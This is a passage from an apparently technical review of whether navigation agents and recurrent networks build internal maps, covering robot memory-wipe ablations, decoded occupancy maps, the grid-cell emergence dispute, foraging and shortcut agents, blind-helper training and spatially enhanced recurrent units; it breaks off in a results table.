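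Recalculating the coordinates also avoids the unfamiliar conditions that a shortened memory created for the blind agent. After a memory wipe, the robot's network is in nearly the same state as at the start of an ordinary episode, except that the robot may already be moving.

| When the memory is emptied | Success rate | SPL | Efficiency when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 m of the goal (the default) | 100% | 0.633 | 0.63 |
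| Every 30 s | 85% | 0.589 | 0.69 |
| Every 10 s | 80% | 0.599 | 0.75 |
| Every 3 s | 75% | 0.559 | 0.75 |
| Never | 40% | 0.323 | 0.81 |

Janny and colleagues report a drop of 25 points when they emptied the memory every 3 seconds. They explain that the robot could no longer remember which places it had explored, and that it got stuck.

The drop is probably smaller than 25 points. The paper gives 14 journeys as the basis for the whole table, but 14 attempts can't produce a success rate of 75% or 40%. Twenty attempts could produce all four of the lower figures, with 17, 16, 15 and 8 successes. The 100% therefore probably comes from the set of 14 journeys and the others from the full set of 20, on which the default agent averaged 92.5%. The drop would then be 17.5 points, and shortening the interval from 30 to 10 seconds, then from 10 to 3, would have led to one fewer successful journey each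 time.

The robot does well with almost no memory. It still reached three quarters of its goals when its memory was wiped every 3 seconds, enough time for about nine decisions and at most 2.1 m of travel. The blind agent needed up to 1,000 steps of memory to do its best. This difference fits the idea that an agent needs a map less when it can sense the walls around it. More frequent wipes also didn't lengthen the robot's successful paths, perhaps because the journeys that failed were the ones that required detours.

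Old information in memory can also do harm. In the 2024 study, the robot sometimes failed to get through a doorway on its first attempt, then quickly gave up and looked for another route. Bono and colleagues suspected that the agent had stored the doorway as blocked, because in simulation it rarely met a passage that was hard to get through but not blocked. They emptied its memory every 10 seconds in all their experiments on the real robot, and it gave up less often. If they were right, the agent's memory held information about the building that affected its route, as a map would. But they report this as an observation, without measurements.

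### Why the robot needs a wipe near the goal

The agent succeeded only 40% of the time when the researchers never emptied its memory. This is probably because the goal's coordinates are relative to the start of the journey and the robot's estimate of its position gets worse along the way, rather than because memory itself is a handicap.

This happens quickly with the noise that Bono and colleagues used in training, which adds a random error of about 1.8° to the odometry's heading at each decision. On a straight 10 m journey at 0.7 m/s, the robot makes about 43 decisions, and the accumulated errors would typically put the estimated position more than a metre to one side of the true one. An agent that relied on this estimate would stop in the wrong place. If the coordinates start afresh 2 m from the goal, the errors accumulate over only about nine decisions, and the sideways error is about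 0.1 m.

Janny and colleagues also attribute the failures to the fixed goal coordinates, and write that refreshing the memory keeps the agent from stopping too early. The refresh both empties the memory and replaces the coordinates. The new coordinates probably account for most of the benefit, because a new start removes the accumulated error. If so, the 40% is evidence of a weakness in the agent's path integration, but not much evidence about its memory of the building.

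The regular wipes also give the agent new coordinates, so the agent loses information but gains accuracy, both of which affect its success. The success rates may therefore slightly understate the memory's value, although the default agent already gets the same gain in accuracy near the goal, where it matters most.

The high success rate on the robot therefore depends on a program outside the network, which detects when the robot is within 2 m of its goal and restarts the agent. When Janny and colleagues replaced the lidar localisation with a method that recognises places from camera images, success fell from 100% to 42.9%, which they link to the agent's failure to stop precisely enough. The less accurate position estimates may also have interfered with the restart.

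### Maps decoded from the robot's memory

Janny and colleagues trained another decoder to turn the memory into an occupancy map of the 3 by 3 m square around the robot. They trained it on simulated homes and evaluated it in the test building, both in simulation and with memories recorded on the real robot. The maps match the building well, even around doors and glass walls. NAVER LABS Europe's *Foundation Models for Robot Navigation* describes the memory as holding "elements of emerging maps".

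The square extends only 1.5 m from the robot in each direction, and the depth cameras face four ways. The current range scan therefore shows most of the free floor inside the square. The memory receives this scan at every decision, so a decoder could produce a good map even if the memory kept nothing from earlier scans.

The errors also suggest that the memory doesn't accumulate a map. They are large in the dead zone, the area the depth cameras can't measure. This zone moves with the robot, so the cameras will often have measured the same patch of floor a second or two earlier. An accumulated map would retain those measurements and fill in the gap.

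Glass is better evidence that the memory adds something, because depth sensors often miss it. But the colour camera may show the frame of a glass wall, and the decoder may have learned from other buildings what usually stands between two posts.

The researchers also combined the small maps from 14 journeys into a plan of the whole building. They placed each map using the robot's position estimates, so the plan's large-scale layout comes from the localisation system. Combining the raw range scans in the same way would also produce a plan, much as conventional mapping software does.

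Neither the paper nor its supplement includes a control that would settle the question, such as a decoder trained on the memory of an untrained network or on the current sensor readings alone. An easy test would be to compare the decoded map just before each memory wipe with the one decoded one decision after it. If the two were equally accurate, the map would have to come from current sensing. Any loss of accuracy would show how much the older memory contributes. Decoding a room that the robot left 20 seconds ago would be a harder and more interesting test.

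Janny and colleagues don't test whether the agent uses the decoded map either. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* reports such a test for an agent in simulated mazes. The agent navigated much worse when the researchers disturbed the most informative dimensions of its memory. The same experiment on the robot could disturb only the dimensions that the map decoder relies on.

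### Which sensors the agent relies on

The range scan affects the agent's behaviour as well as the decoded maps. Janny and colleagues replaced one kind of input at a time with readings from other buildings and calculated Shapley values, this time to divide the agent's success among its sensors. Odometry and the range scan contributed far more than the camera, the lidar localisation and the previous action.

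The localisation's low rank is hard to reconcile with the results on the robot. Success fell by more than half when the camera-based method replaced this localisation, and removing it from the agent's inputs in the 2024 study lowered success from 40% to 25%. A ranking by average contribution may understate the importance of localisation, because a good position estimate matters most in the last metre of a journey.

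Camera images do affect the agent on the robot, since randomly altering them at test time raised its success rate by about 15%. NAVER LABS Europe writes that the agent "completely" ignores the camera because the scan already provides what it needs, but this can't be quite right for the robot. The camera may add little useful information and still cause trouble when real images look different from simulated ones. An experiment by the laboratory supports this. When the researchers used extra training signals to make the agent rely on its camera, it still navigated very well in simulation, but on the robot its success rate fell to zero and it repeated the same behaviour indefinitely.

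An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (Sadek, Bono and colleagues, 2021), seems to show the opposite. It tested agents on a small robot, LoCoBot, over 11 journeys in a furnished castle and 10 in a modern office. The agents had a colour and depth camera and received an updated direction to the goal at every step. An agent trained only on Gibson buildings reached all its goals in the castle but only half in the office. After further training on a scan of each building, it reached 91% of its goals in the castle and 100% in the office.

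Sadek and colleagues measured how strongly small changes in each input would affect the chosen action. The camera's influence was low on straight stretches and rose when the robot had to turn or when boxes blocked its way. It mostly stayed low when the same boxes stood to one side. The influence of the goal direction hardly changed.

The two studies are compatible, because the LoCoBot could detect obstacles only with its camera, while Rookie also has the range scan. Also, the 2021 method measures how sensitive a single action is to its inputs, whereas the Shapley values measure the effect on whole journeys. Sadek and colleagues didn't examine their agents' memory, but they found that noise in simulated movement harmed the agent much more than most kinds of image noise, which anticipated the later work on realistic motion.

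### Long detours and tunnel vision

If the agent remembers the building well, its memory should help when the direct route is blocked. Janny and colleagues describe one such journey in detail, recorded during a demonstration in a crowded building. They tracked the agent's value estimate, which is its prediction of future reward and is not used to steer the robot.

People were blocking the door the robot had chosen. It turned south to look for another way, and the value estimate fell. It tried to go north again but found only glass panels, and the estimate became negative. When the robot gave up on this route, the estimate rose sharply. The robot returned to the blocked area, took a different door and reached the goal, where the estimate settled at 2.5, the reward for arriving.

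The researchers see some evidence here that the agent compares whole routes. The sharp rise in the estimate is suggestive because it came before the robot had made much progress. But the estimate also depends on the current scan and the direction of the goal, so it might have risen simply because the robot had turned away from the glass and had open floor ahead. This is also a single episode, which the researchers chose and interpreted afterwards. They could test their explanation by clearing the memory just before the robot turned back. If the estimate still rose as sharply, the rise wouldn't depend on remembering the other door.

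On other journeys, long-range planning clearly failed. Janny and colleagues compared the robot's decisions in 60 episodes with those of a planner that had the floor plan. The decisions often matched near doors and other bottlenecks. The robot failed every time on one journey, where the walking route was much longer than the straight line to the goal. The supplement describes such failures as "tunnel vision".

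As with the blind agent's poor long-range predictions, such a failure doesn't prove that the agent has no map, but a map of the places it had visited would keep the robot from searching the same dead end twice. Researchers could test for such a map in simulation, with exact odometry so that the agent doesn't need to refresh its coordinates. They would let the agent explore a dead end, erase its memory at the exit in half the runs, and count how often it went back in.

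## Spatial codes in networks trained on path integration, foraging and shortcuts

If navigating is enough to make a network form a map, networks trained on other spatial tasks should form one too. Researchers have examined networks trained to track their own position, search for food, or choose between two routes. They mostly looked for a spatial code, meaning activity that reveals where the agent is. A spatial code is less than a map because it need not contain anything about walls or other places. Researchers often found spatial codes, but usually in networks that were trained using the agent's true position or received visual input showing the agent's location.

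### Grid cells

*Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008) explains that a foraging rodent can return home in a roughly straight line without outside cues, so its brain must be doing path integration. In 2005, neuroscientists found cells in the entorhinal cortex, which feeds into the hippocampus, that seemed suited to this task. Each of these grid cells fires whenever the animal stands on any corner of a regular triangular lattice covering the floor.

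Grid cells come in groups called modules. All the cells in a module have lattices with the same spacing and orientation, but each lattice is shifted by a different amount. A rat has only a handful of modules, each with its own spacing.

This arrangement lets a few cells distinguish many positions. Suppose a corridor has marks every metre from 0 to 11 m. One module has three cells that each fire every 3 m, and another has four cells that each fire every 4 m. At the 7 m mark, the active cells are the one that fires at 1, 4, 7 and 10 m and the one that fires at 3, 7 and 11 m. Only the 7 m mark activates both. Every other mark also has its own pair, so seven cells can distinguish twelve positions. The code is also easy to update, because each module switches to its next cell when the animal walks 1 m forward, wherever it is in the corridor.

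In *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, Dorrell and Whittington (2026) argue that this easy updating is why cells in a module are shifted copies of one another. In their simulations, a small network that only had to encode position did best with cells that fired at several irregularly spaced places. It formed grid modules when it also had to update the code from movement.

Grid cells give an animal its position, roughly as the GPS+Compass sensor does for a blind agent. Their lattice of firing fields doesn't show where the walls are.

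### Networks that learn to track their position

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 recurrent units to do path integration. At each step, the network receives the speed and direction of a simulated animal in an empty arena, and has to output the animal's coordinates. Training minimises

$$\text{average of } \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2 \;+\; \text{penalty on large weights} \;+\; \text{penalty on activity},$$

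where $p_t$ is the true position and $\hat{p}_t$ the network's estimate. The penalty on activity stands for the energy that brain cells use. This is a much more direct training signal than the reward in point-goal navigation, because the network gets the correct position at every step.

After training, some units were active at regularly spaced places, in a grid-like pattern. Others responded along a wall, in parallel bands or in irregular patches. Neuroscientists have recorded cells of all these kinds in the entorhinal cortex. The units that responded to walls appeared earlier in training than the grid-like ones, and the corresponding cells appear in the same order in young rats.

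However, the match with real grid cells was loose. The lattices repeated only a few times, and their form depended on the arena. Square arenas tended to produce rectangular lattices, whereas a rat's grid cells usually keep triangular lattices even in a square box. Cueva and Wei point out that laboratory rats have been in spaces of various shapes, while each network had been in only one.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, published the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a network to output the activity of simulated place cells, which each fire in one part of the arena. After training, some units in a layer after the network's LSTM resembled grid cells. They then gave this network to a navigation agent and reported that the grid-like units enabled the agent to take shortcuts like those of mammals.

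Such shortcuts are good evidence that the agent represents its own location and its goal's. But path integration alone could produce them, as Bennett pointed out for animals, so the agent doesn't need a map of the walls to take them.

### The objection that researchers built the grids in

Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like representations emerge "in a generic network trained to path integrate". Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested this by training more than 11,000 networks to track position in a simulated arena 2.2 m square. They varied the type of network, the training algorithm and the form of the output, among other things. Most networks learned to track position to within 10 cm, but few developed grid-like units, even though the researchers concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids. They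 counted a network as having grid-like units if even one unit had a high enough grid score, which measures sixfold symmetry.

The form of the output had the biggest effect on whether grids formed. Networks that had to output coordinates didn't form grids, and neither did networks trained on place cells with a simple bell-shaped response. Grids appeared when the simulated place cells' activity fell below its usual level just outside each cell's preferred spot. The version that worked, called a difference of softmaxes, is approximately a narrow bump minus a wide one, each scaled to the same total.

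To see why the trough matters, we can break the target into waves. The strength of waves with frequency $k$ is roughly

$$F(k) = e^{-\sigma_E^2 k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_I^2 k^2/2},$$

where $\sigma_E$ is the width of the narrow bump and $\sigma_I$ the width of the wide one. Without the wide bump, only the first term remains. It is largest at $k = 0$, so no repeating pattern stands out. With the wide bump, the two terms cancel at $k = 0$, and the strongest waves have the frequency

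$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(\sigma_I^2/\sigma_E^2)}{\sigma_I^2 - \sigma_E^2}}.$$

For widths of 12 and 24 cm, this gives a wavelength of $2\pi/k^* \approx 78$ cm. A network with limited capacity reproduces the target best if its units use waves of about this length. Three such waves at 60° to one another add up to a hexagonal grid. Doubling both widths doubles the wavelength, so the researcher's choice of target sets the spacing of the grid.

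Schaeffer and colleagues found that grid spacing in their trained networks rose with the width of the target, and that almost every network formed only one module. When they made the simulated place cells more realistic, giving each cell several bumps of different sizes, the networks tracked position just as accurately but formed no grids.

The sweep shows that a network can be very good at path integration without any grid-like units. It doesn't directly refute Cueva and Wei, who got lattices in networks that output coordinates. Those networks had internal noise and a penalty on activity, neither of which is among the main settings that Schaeffer and colleagues list.

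### The reply, and where the dispute stands

The analysis of waves in the target comes from the other side of the dispute. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019) had already proposed in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* that trained networks form grids only if their targets have the right wave content, and that the grids are hexagonal rather than square if the units' activity can't be negative. They replied to the objection in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022), arguing that it fitted their theory entirely because hexagonal grids appeared robustly where the theory predicted them and not elsewhere.

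Both sides therefore agree that the target matters, but they disagree about whether path integration causes grids to form under these conditions. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) argue in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the target is responsible. Their best evidence comes from the work of Sorscher and colleagues, in which a network with no movement signal, trained only to reproduce the same targets, also developed grid-like units.

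Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute that the grids are robust. Sorscher and colleagues had varied the target width only from 11 to 13 cm in their reply. Schaeffer and colleagues varied it from 8 to 20 cm and found that small changes could make the grids disappear. Sorscher and colleagues had also released a network, similar to Banino's, that formed square lattices from simple bell-shaped targets. It was trained with dropout, which switches off units at random, in this case half of them at a time. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced the dropout, or changed the learning rate or training algorithm, the lattices vanished, but the network still tracked position well.

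This is strong evidence against calling the effect generic. Even Sorscher and colleagues had criticised Banino's result, finding its hexagonal patterns no more regular than those in smoothed random noise. Part of the remaining disagreement is about presentation. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, a later version of the theory by Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, states in its highlights that networks trained to path integrate with non-negative activity develop hexagonal grid cells, but doesn't mention the special targets there.

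Dorrell and Whittington count two more rebuttals after the reply. They don't think the need for careful tuning is fatal, because the brain could use the right settings. A more serious problem is that nobody has observed place cells with the required trough. They still see wide agreement that grid cells make sense as a precise position code that the brain can update from movement using limited, non-negative activity.

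Their main evidence that path integration matters is the orientation of the lattices. Networks that only have to encode position can form hexagonal units, but the units fall into two groups rotated 30° from each other, which doesn't happen in real modules. When the networks also have to path integrate, the lattices line up. Networks form several modules only when training stops rewarding them for further separating positions that are already easy to tell apart. Schaeffer later trained networks along these lines and obtained several aligned modules, so the two sides disagree less than the series of rebuttals suggests. The review favours a theory that its writers helped to develop.

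Dorrell and Whittington cite two studies in which ordinary recurrent networks formed grid units but could still path integrate without them. Units with band-like responses tracked position.

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior*, provide further evidence that grids and accuracy can occur separately. They trained five networks with different kinds of unit on the same position-tracking task. Spiking units communicate in all-or-nothing pulses. Some versions could learn their own firing thresholds, and some had a graded signal to help them add up small movements. The table compares the networks' errors, calculated from the paper's percentages, with the plain spiking network's error set to 100.

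| Units | Error | Spatial pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking | 100 | No clear grid |
| Spiking, learned thresholds | 51 | Grid |
| Spiking, graded signal | 46 | No clear grid |
| Spiking, both additions | 32 | Grid |
| Continuous activity | 40 | Square grid |

The most accurate network had grids. The network with only the graded signal had none, but it still did slightly better than the one with only learned thresholds. The absence of grid-like units in a navigation agent therefore doesn't show that the agent has no code for its position.

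### Agents that forage

The networks in these experiments were trained only to track position, which an animal does in order to do something else, such as get back to food. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, trained agents to survive in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares, with a new layout in every episode. Each agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it and has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Its reward is 0.5 per step while its health, food, water and energy are all above half, and 0.2 less for each one that falls below.

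The agent has a GRU memory of 512 numbers and is model-free, so it has no separate model of the world for trying out actions in advance. In a new arena, it first walked in widening loops around its starting point. Later it returned to places where it had found food, often by direct routes. Agents without a recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

Across 7,978 decisions about which food patch to revisit, the agents preferred patches where they had seen more food animals and patches they had visited recently, and tended to avoid those where they had met more predators. Their choices therefore depended on what had happened at particular places, which were often out of view.

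Simmons-Edler and colleagues next trained linear decoders to read the agent's movements from its memory. The decoders predicted better than chance where the agent was, relative to a fixed frame, 50 to 100 steps earlier and later. The researchers interpret this as long-range memory and planning, which they say can arise without an explicit model of the world.

However, the agents also had a second training signal. In addition to choosing actions, the network had to estimate its position relative to its starting point, and training penalised the squared error,

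$$L_{\text{aux}} = \text{average of } \lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert^2.$$

This is the same signal that Cueva and Wei used, here given a small weight of 0.025 alongside the reward. When the researchers removed it, the decoders' accuracy fell to chance, and the agents did worse in large arenas but not in small ones. Foraging alone had not produced a position code that a linear decoder could read, even though a better sense of position would have helped the agents survive. A non-linear decoder might have found one, but the drop in performance suggests that the agents had lost some information about their position.

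Being able to decode future positions is also weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the present position may be enough to predict them. The agent starts in the middle of the arena, 48 squares from each edge. If it is now 40 squares east of the start, it can go only about 8 squares further east but almost 90 west. A decoder given only the present position can therefore predict that the agent was probably further west 100 steps ago and will probably be further west in 100 steps. This would explain why past and future positions both became undecodable when the position training stopped. However, the decoders for past and future relied on increasingly different units at longer intervals, which would be odd if both used only the present position. Testing a decoder that receives only the true present position would show how much is left for planning to explain.

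In an appendix on future designs, Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that their agents "do not yet use structured maps". This describes how they built the agents. They didn't test whether a map had formed, and doing so would have been difficult because they couldn't record the exact locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes, which a decoder would have had to recover. The agents' choice of patches suggests that they remember some places and what happened there. A rough graph of places could provide this memory.

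### Agents that learn about a shortcut

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning*, studied agents that learned to find an invisible target in a single small maze without any position training. The target is at the end of a corridor, and the agent usually has to take a long detour through the corridor's entrance to reach it. Sometimes a pink wall in the middle of the corridor is missing, which opens a shortcut. The agent senses the distance and colour of the nearest wall along 12 lines of sight, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target within 200 steps.

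Liu and Borisyuk varied the probability $p$ that the shortcut was open in a training episode. Every agent quickly learned the long route. With $p = 0.1$, agents took the shortcut in only about half of the test episodes in which it was open, even at the end of training. With $p$ at 0.3 or more, they took it almost every time.

An agent with a good map of the maze should take the shortcut as soon as it sees the opening, however rare the opening has been. The agents trained with $p = 0.1$ didn't, which suggests that they had learned two routes separately and had too little practice with one of them. Liu and Borisyuk think these agents might also have reached the best strategy with more training. All the agents had encountered the open shortcut during training, so it wasn't a new route by Bennett's standard. An agent trained with $p = 0$ would have been more interesting, since it could use the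 opening only by inferring where it led.

The researchers also mapped where in the maze each of the 64 units in the agents' GRU memory was active, and measured how much each unit's activity varied between nearby points. This variation fell while the agents were learning the long route, then stopped changing. Shortcut use kept improving long afterwards, so a stable code for position wasn't enough for good route choice.

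To look for plans, Liu and Borisyuk compared the whole memory on the way to the shortcut with the memory on the way to the entrance. They paired each memory $u_i$ from one group with a memory $v_i$ from the other so that the total distance was as small as possible, and calculated

$$W = \frac{1}{N D} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert u_i - v_i \rVert,$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $D$ the largest distance between any two memories. If $W$ is 0, the memories are the same on both routes. The value rose during training, together with shortcut use.

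The pink wall could have caused this difference, because trained agents mostly take the long route when the wall is there and the shortcut when it isn't. Liu and Borisyuk therefore repeated the comparison using only episodes with an open shortcut. They also made all the agents follow one agent's recorded actions, so that every network received the same inputs. The difference still grew with training, so they conclude that the memory encodes the route the agent intends to take as well as its location.

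The two controls rule out changes in what the agents saw during training, but not a difference in heading. An agent on its way to the shortcut faces a different direction from one on its way to the entrance, even at the same spot, so its 12 lines of sight meet different walls. A network that had become more sensitive to the view ahead would also produce a rising $W$. Comparing only memories with the same position and heading would rule out this explanation.

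### What a spatial code seems to require

The table compares the conditions under which these codes appeared.

| Study | What training rewards | What the network senses | Environment | Test for a spatial code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cueva and Wei | True position at every step | Speed and direction | One empty arena | Where each unit is active |
| Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Survival, plus true position | The nearby squares and its own condition | New layout every episode | Linear decoding of position |
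| Liu and Borisyuk | Reaching the target | Distance and colour of walls | One maze with a wall that can open | Where each unit is active, and differences between routes |

The agents in the shortcut maze developed a position code from reward alone, but their task made this easy. The maze and target never moved, so the view of the walls usually showed where the agent was, and the network could learn the best action for each place. Every layout was new to the foraging agents, so they had to add up their movements, and reward alone didn't teach them to do this in a form that the decoders could read. The camera agent that Wijmans and colleagues trained without a GPS+Compass sensor had much the same difficulty.

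A position code therefore seems to need either inputs that reveal position or direct training to predict it. Grid-like units need further conditions, such as particular training targets or limits on activity. The blind agent was not trained to predict its position, but it received its exact position at every step, so the information about walls in its memory is the more interesting finding. None of these other studies looked for an equivalent.

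Position labels may be unnecessary if the network's design makes movements easy to add up. In *MapFormers*, Rambaud, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) trained transformers on sequences of moves and objects on a grid. The network has to predict the next object without being told which items in the sequence are moves. Because the objects are placed at random, it can correctly predict one it has already seen only by working out that it has returned to the same square. For example, up, right, right, down leads to the same place as right, right.

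The network assigns each item a set of learned angles $\theta_s$ and represents its position by their running total,

$$\theta_{0 \to t} = \sum_{s \le t} \theta_s.$$

If "up" and "down" get opposite angles and objects get zero, the sum of the angles depends only on where the agent is. The model has to learn these angles, but the addition is built in. Rambaud and colleagues report near-perfect results on sequences unlike those in training, while standard transformers fail on them.

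## Training methods that build spatial memory on purpose

Extra training aimed at memory can improve an agent's spatial memory beyond what ordinary navigation training produces. *Teaching Agents how to Map* (2021) reported this for agents that must visit several objects in order. Their mapping improved when training also made them keep track of where the objects were. Two later methods go further. One uses blind helper agents to train a sighted agent's memory, and the other changes the equation that updates the memory. The reported gains from both are large, but better memory explains only part of them.

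### Blind helpers as a training signal

Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with a Mole*, trained an agent with a colour and depth camera and a GRU memory of 512 numbers. The helpers resemble the probe agents of the transplant experiment, except that their mistakes change the memory they receive:

1. The sighted agent walks an ordinary journey through a training building.
2. Every 3 m along the way, the researchers copy its memory and give it to 20 helpers. Each helper has its own sub-goal, 3 to 5 m away in a straight line.
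3. Each helper walks towards its sub-goal without a camera. It receives only the copied memory, the sub-goal's location and its own previous action.
4. At every step, the simulator works out which action the shortest path requires, and the training algorithm compares the helper's choice with it.
5. The algorithm traces the errors back through the helpers into the sighted agent's network and adjusts both.

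If $r_t$ is the copied memory, $g_j$ the $j$-th sub-goal and $a^*_{k,j}$ the correct action at the helper's $k$-th step, training minimises

$$L = -\sum_k \sum_j \log p(a^*_{k,j} \mid r_t, g_j, \text{the helper's earlier actions}).$$

The loss falls when the helpers give the correct actions a higher probability.

If the way to a sub-goal is almost straight, a helper can reach it without knowing about any walls, so Bono and colleagues kept only sub-goals whose walking distance was at least 1.5 times the straight-line distance. Sub-goals far outside the area the sighted agent has seen are no use either, because the helper would have to guess from typical floor plans.

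After 50 million steps, the researchers discarded the helpers, gave the sighted agent a new output layer for choosing actions, and trained it for another 50 million steps by ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Why the helpers must be blind

Suppose the sighted agent has walked around a pillar and is about to bump into it. A training signal to turn left at that point can teach it to remember the pillar, or just to turn when it sees one. Bono and colleagues argue that training will favour the second solution. It needs no memory, and the correction travels back through only one step of the network. If a correction shrinks by a tenth at each step, it loses more than 99% of its strength after 50 steps, so behaviour that depends on old observations is hard to learn.

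A blind helper can't see the pillar, so it can reliably avoid the pillar only if the sighted agent stored it in its memory. This training method applies the reasoning that Wijmans and colleagues used to explain why sighted agents showed no clear map.

### Gains in simulation and on a robot

Bono and colleagues compared several training methods for the first 50 million steps. "Imitation" means training the sighted agent itself to copy shortest-path actions. In the noisy tests, the images, depth readings and movements contained errors that the agents had not encountered in training.

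| First phase of training | Success | SPL | Success with noise | SPL with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 0.717 | 74.6% | 0.558 |
| Imitation, main journeys only | 92.0% | 0.796 | 76.0% | 0.617 |
| Imitation plus drawing a map | 94.9% | 0.804 | 76.7% | 0.612 |
| Imitation, main and short journeys | 94.2% | 0.801 | 89.6% | 0.740 |
| Helpers only | 92.9% | 0.773 | 86.8% | 0.688 |
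| Imitation plus helpers, memory as a constant input | 92.8% | 0.774 | 90.9% | 0.733 |
| Imitation plus helpers, memory as the helper's starting state | 95.5% | 0.803 | 80.7% | 0.625 |

The paper's main results list 95.5% success without noise and 90.9% with it for a single method. Its comparison of variants shows that these scores come from two different agents, the last two in the table.

The agent in the fourth row walked the helpers' short journeys itself with its camera on, so it is the best available test of whether blindness is essential. Compared with the agent whose helpers received the memory as a constant input, it did slightly better without noise and slightly worse with noise, though slightly better by SPL. So most of the improvement over plain imitation seems to come from the short, winding journeys, whether or not the agent that walks them can see.

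The helpers seem to let agents learn more from each image. The agent that trained only through helpers saw 2.5 million images in the first phase, a twentieth of what the others in the top half of the table saw, and still beat the agents trained with reinforcement learning and plain imitation. This is hard to explain unless the helpers provide a richer training signal.

The researchers also ran four systems on a LoCoBot robot in an office with thick carpets and large windows. The agent trained with helpers and imitation reached 9 of 11 goals, against 8 for the agent that had walked the short journeys itself, 5 for the agent trained with reinforcement learning and 4 for a conventional program that builds a map and plans on it. The helper-trained agent also took shorter paths than the runner-up (SPL 0.456 against 0.363), but eleven journeys are too few to show which of the two is better. In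 the noise-free simulator, the mapping program succeeded as often as any of the agents (95.7%) and had a higher SPL (0.899), but noise cut its success to 27.9%.

### A useful memory or an accurate one

A more obvious way to put a map into memory is to train the agent to draw one, as in the third row of the table. A second network drew the floor plan from the agent's memory, and errors in the drawing were used to train the memory. Bono and colleagues object that this rewards detail the agent may never need, and that precise detail learned in a simulator can be a handicap outside it. Their helpers reward the memory only for getting an agent to a nearby place.

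The map-drawing agent's poor score under noise seems to support them, but that agent never trained on the short journeys, which alone raised success under noise from 76.0% to 89.6%. Drawing a map added 2.9 points without noise and 0.7 with it, compared with otherwise identical training. A fair comparison would combine map drawing with the short journeys.

The researchers also used each agent's memory after the first phase to decode maps of the area it had seen. The reinforcement-learning agent's maps had an IoU of 31.0%, compared with 19.8% for the helper-trained agent's. They then picked ten reachable points on each true map and planned routes to them on the decoded one. The planner found routes to 66.5% of the points on the helper-trained agent's maps and 37.9% on the reinforcement-learning agent's. With noise, the figures were 64.8% and 18.4%, respectively.

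A map with every wall missing would score 100% on this test, so the higher figure may only mean that the decoder marked more floor as free. To catch such errors, the researchers also compared the length $\ell$ of each planned route with the true shortest length $\ell^*$, giving each route found a score of

$$\min\left(\frac{\ell}{\ell^*}, \frac{\ell^*}{\ell}\right)$$

and each failure a zero. The helper-trained agent averaged 0.147 and the other 0.101, both very low. Even this measure is too kind to an empty map. If the true route is 6 m and the straight line 5 m, a map without walls scores 0.83. Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024), in the conference version of *Learning with a Mole*, call the decoding study "speculative", which is a fair description.

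### What plain recurrent memory does badly

The helper method does not change the memory's design. Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*, argue that this design is a problem because LSTMs and GRUs are good at remembering what happened in which order but bad at combining observations made from different positions.

They tested this without navigation. A simulated robot makes random moves. At each step, the network receives the coordinates of one landmark as seen from the robot, a label of 0 or 1, and the robot's exact egomotion. At the end, the network has to list all the labels in order and give every landmark's coordinates as seen from the robot's final position. After 15 steps, every network in the comparison recalled the labels perfectly. The LSTM and GRU made large errors on the coordinates, especially those of early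 landmarks, and S4 and Mamba, two newer designs known for long memory, did even worse.

The coordinates are harder because they change whenever the robot moves. Take a landmark 3 m straight ahead, at (3, 0), with the second coordinate counting metres to the left. If the robot turns left by 90°, the landmark is now 3 m to its right, at (0, −3). For a left turn by an angle $\theta$, the new coordinates are

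$$x' = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

At every step, the network has to multiply the remembered $x$ and $y$ of every stored landmark by the turn it has just received. It can keep a label unchanged.

An LSTM calculates its candidate new values as

$$g_t = \tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b),$$

which adds the input to the memory but doesn't multiply them. Its gates do multiply, so an LSTM can approximate a rotation, but they are limited to values between 0 and 1 and also have to control what the network keeps. The spatially enhanced recurrent unit (SRU) adds one factor:

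$$s_t = W_s x_t + b_s, \qquad g_t = \tanh\big(s_t \odot (W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)\big).$$

The new factor $s_t$ depends only on the current input and can take any value, positive or negative. One memory entry can then hold $x\cos\theta$ and another $y\sin\theta$, and the weights $W_h$ can add them at the next step. The network does not have to use the factor this way, but with the factor, its errors on the landmark test were low for both early and late landmarks.

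The full version also changes the gates. It combines the LSTM's $i_t$ and $f_t$ into one fraction of the old value to keep,

$$r_t = i_t\,(1 - (1-f_t)^2) + (1-i_t)\,f_t^2.$$

With $f_t = 0.9$, this fraction can range from 0.81 to 0.99, so the network can hold a value for a long time without pushing $f_t$ to its limit, where learning slows down.

### Long-range navigation with the new unit

Yang and colleagues then trained a simulated robot on wheeled legs to reach goals up to 30 m away, using a forward-facing depth camera with a range of 10 m. The robot also received its own speed and the goal's position relative to itself. The table gives success rates over 4,800 episodes in new environments.

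| Memory | Overall | Stairs | Mazes | Pillars | Pits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 61.0% | 35.7% | 68.1% | 73.6% | 66.7% |
| LSTM | 63.5% | 33.1% | 70.3% | 78.2% | 72.7% |
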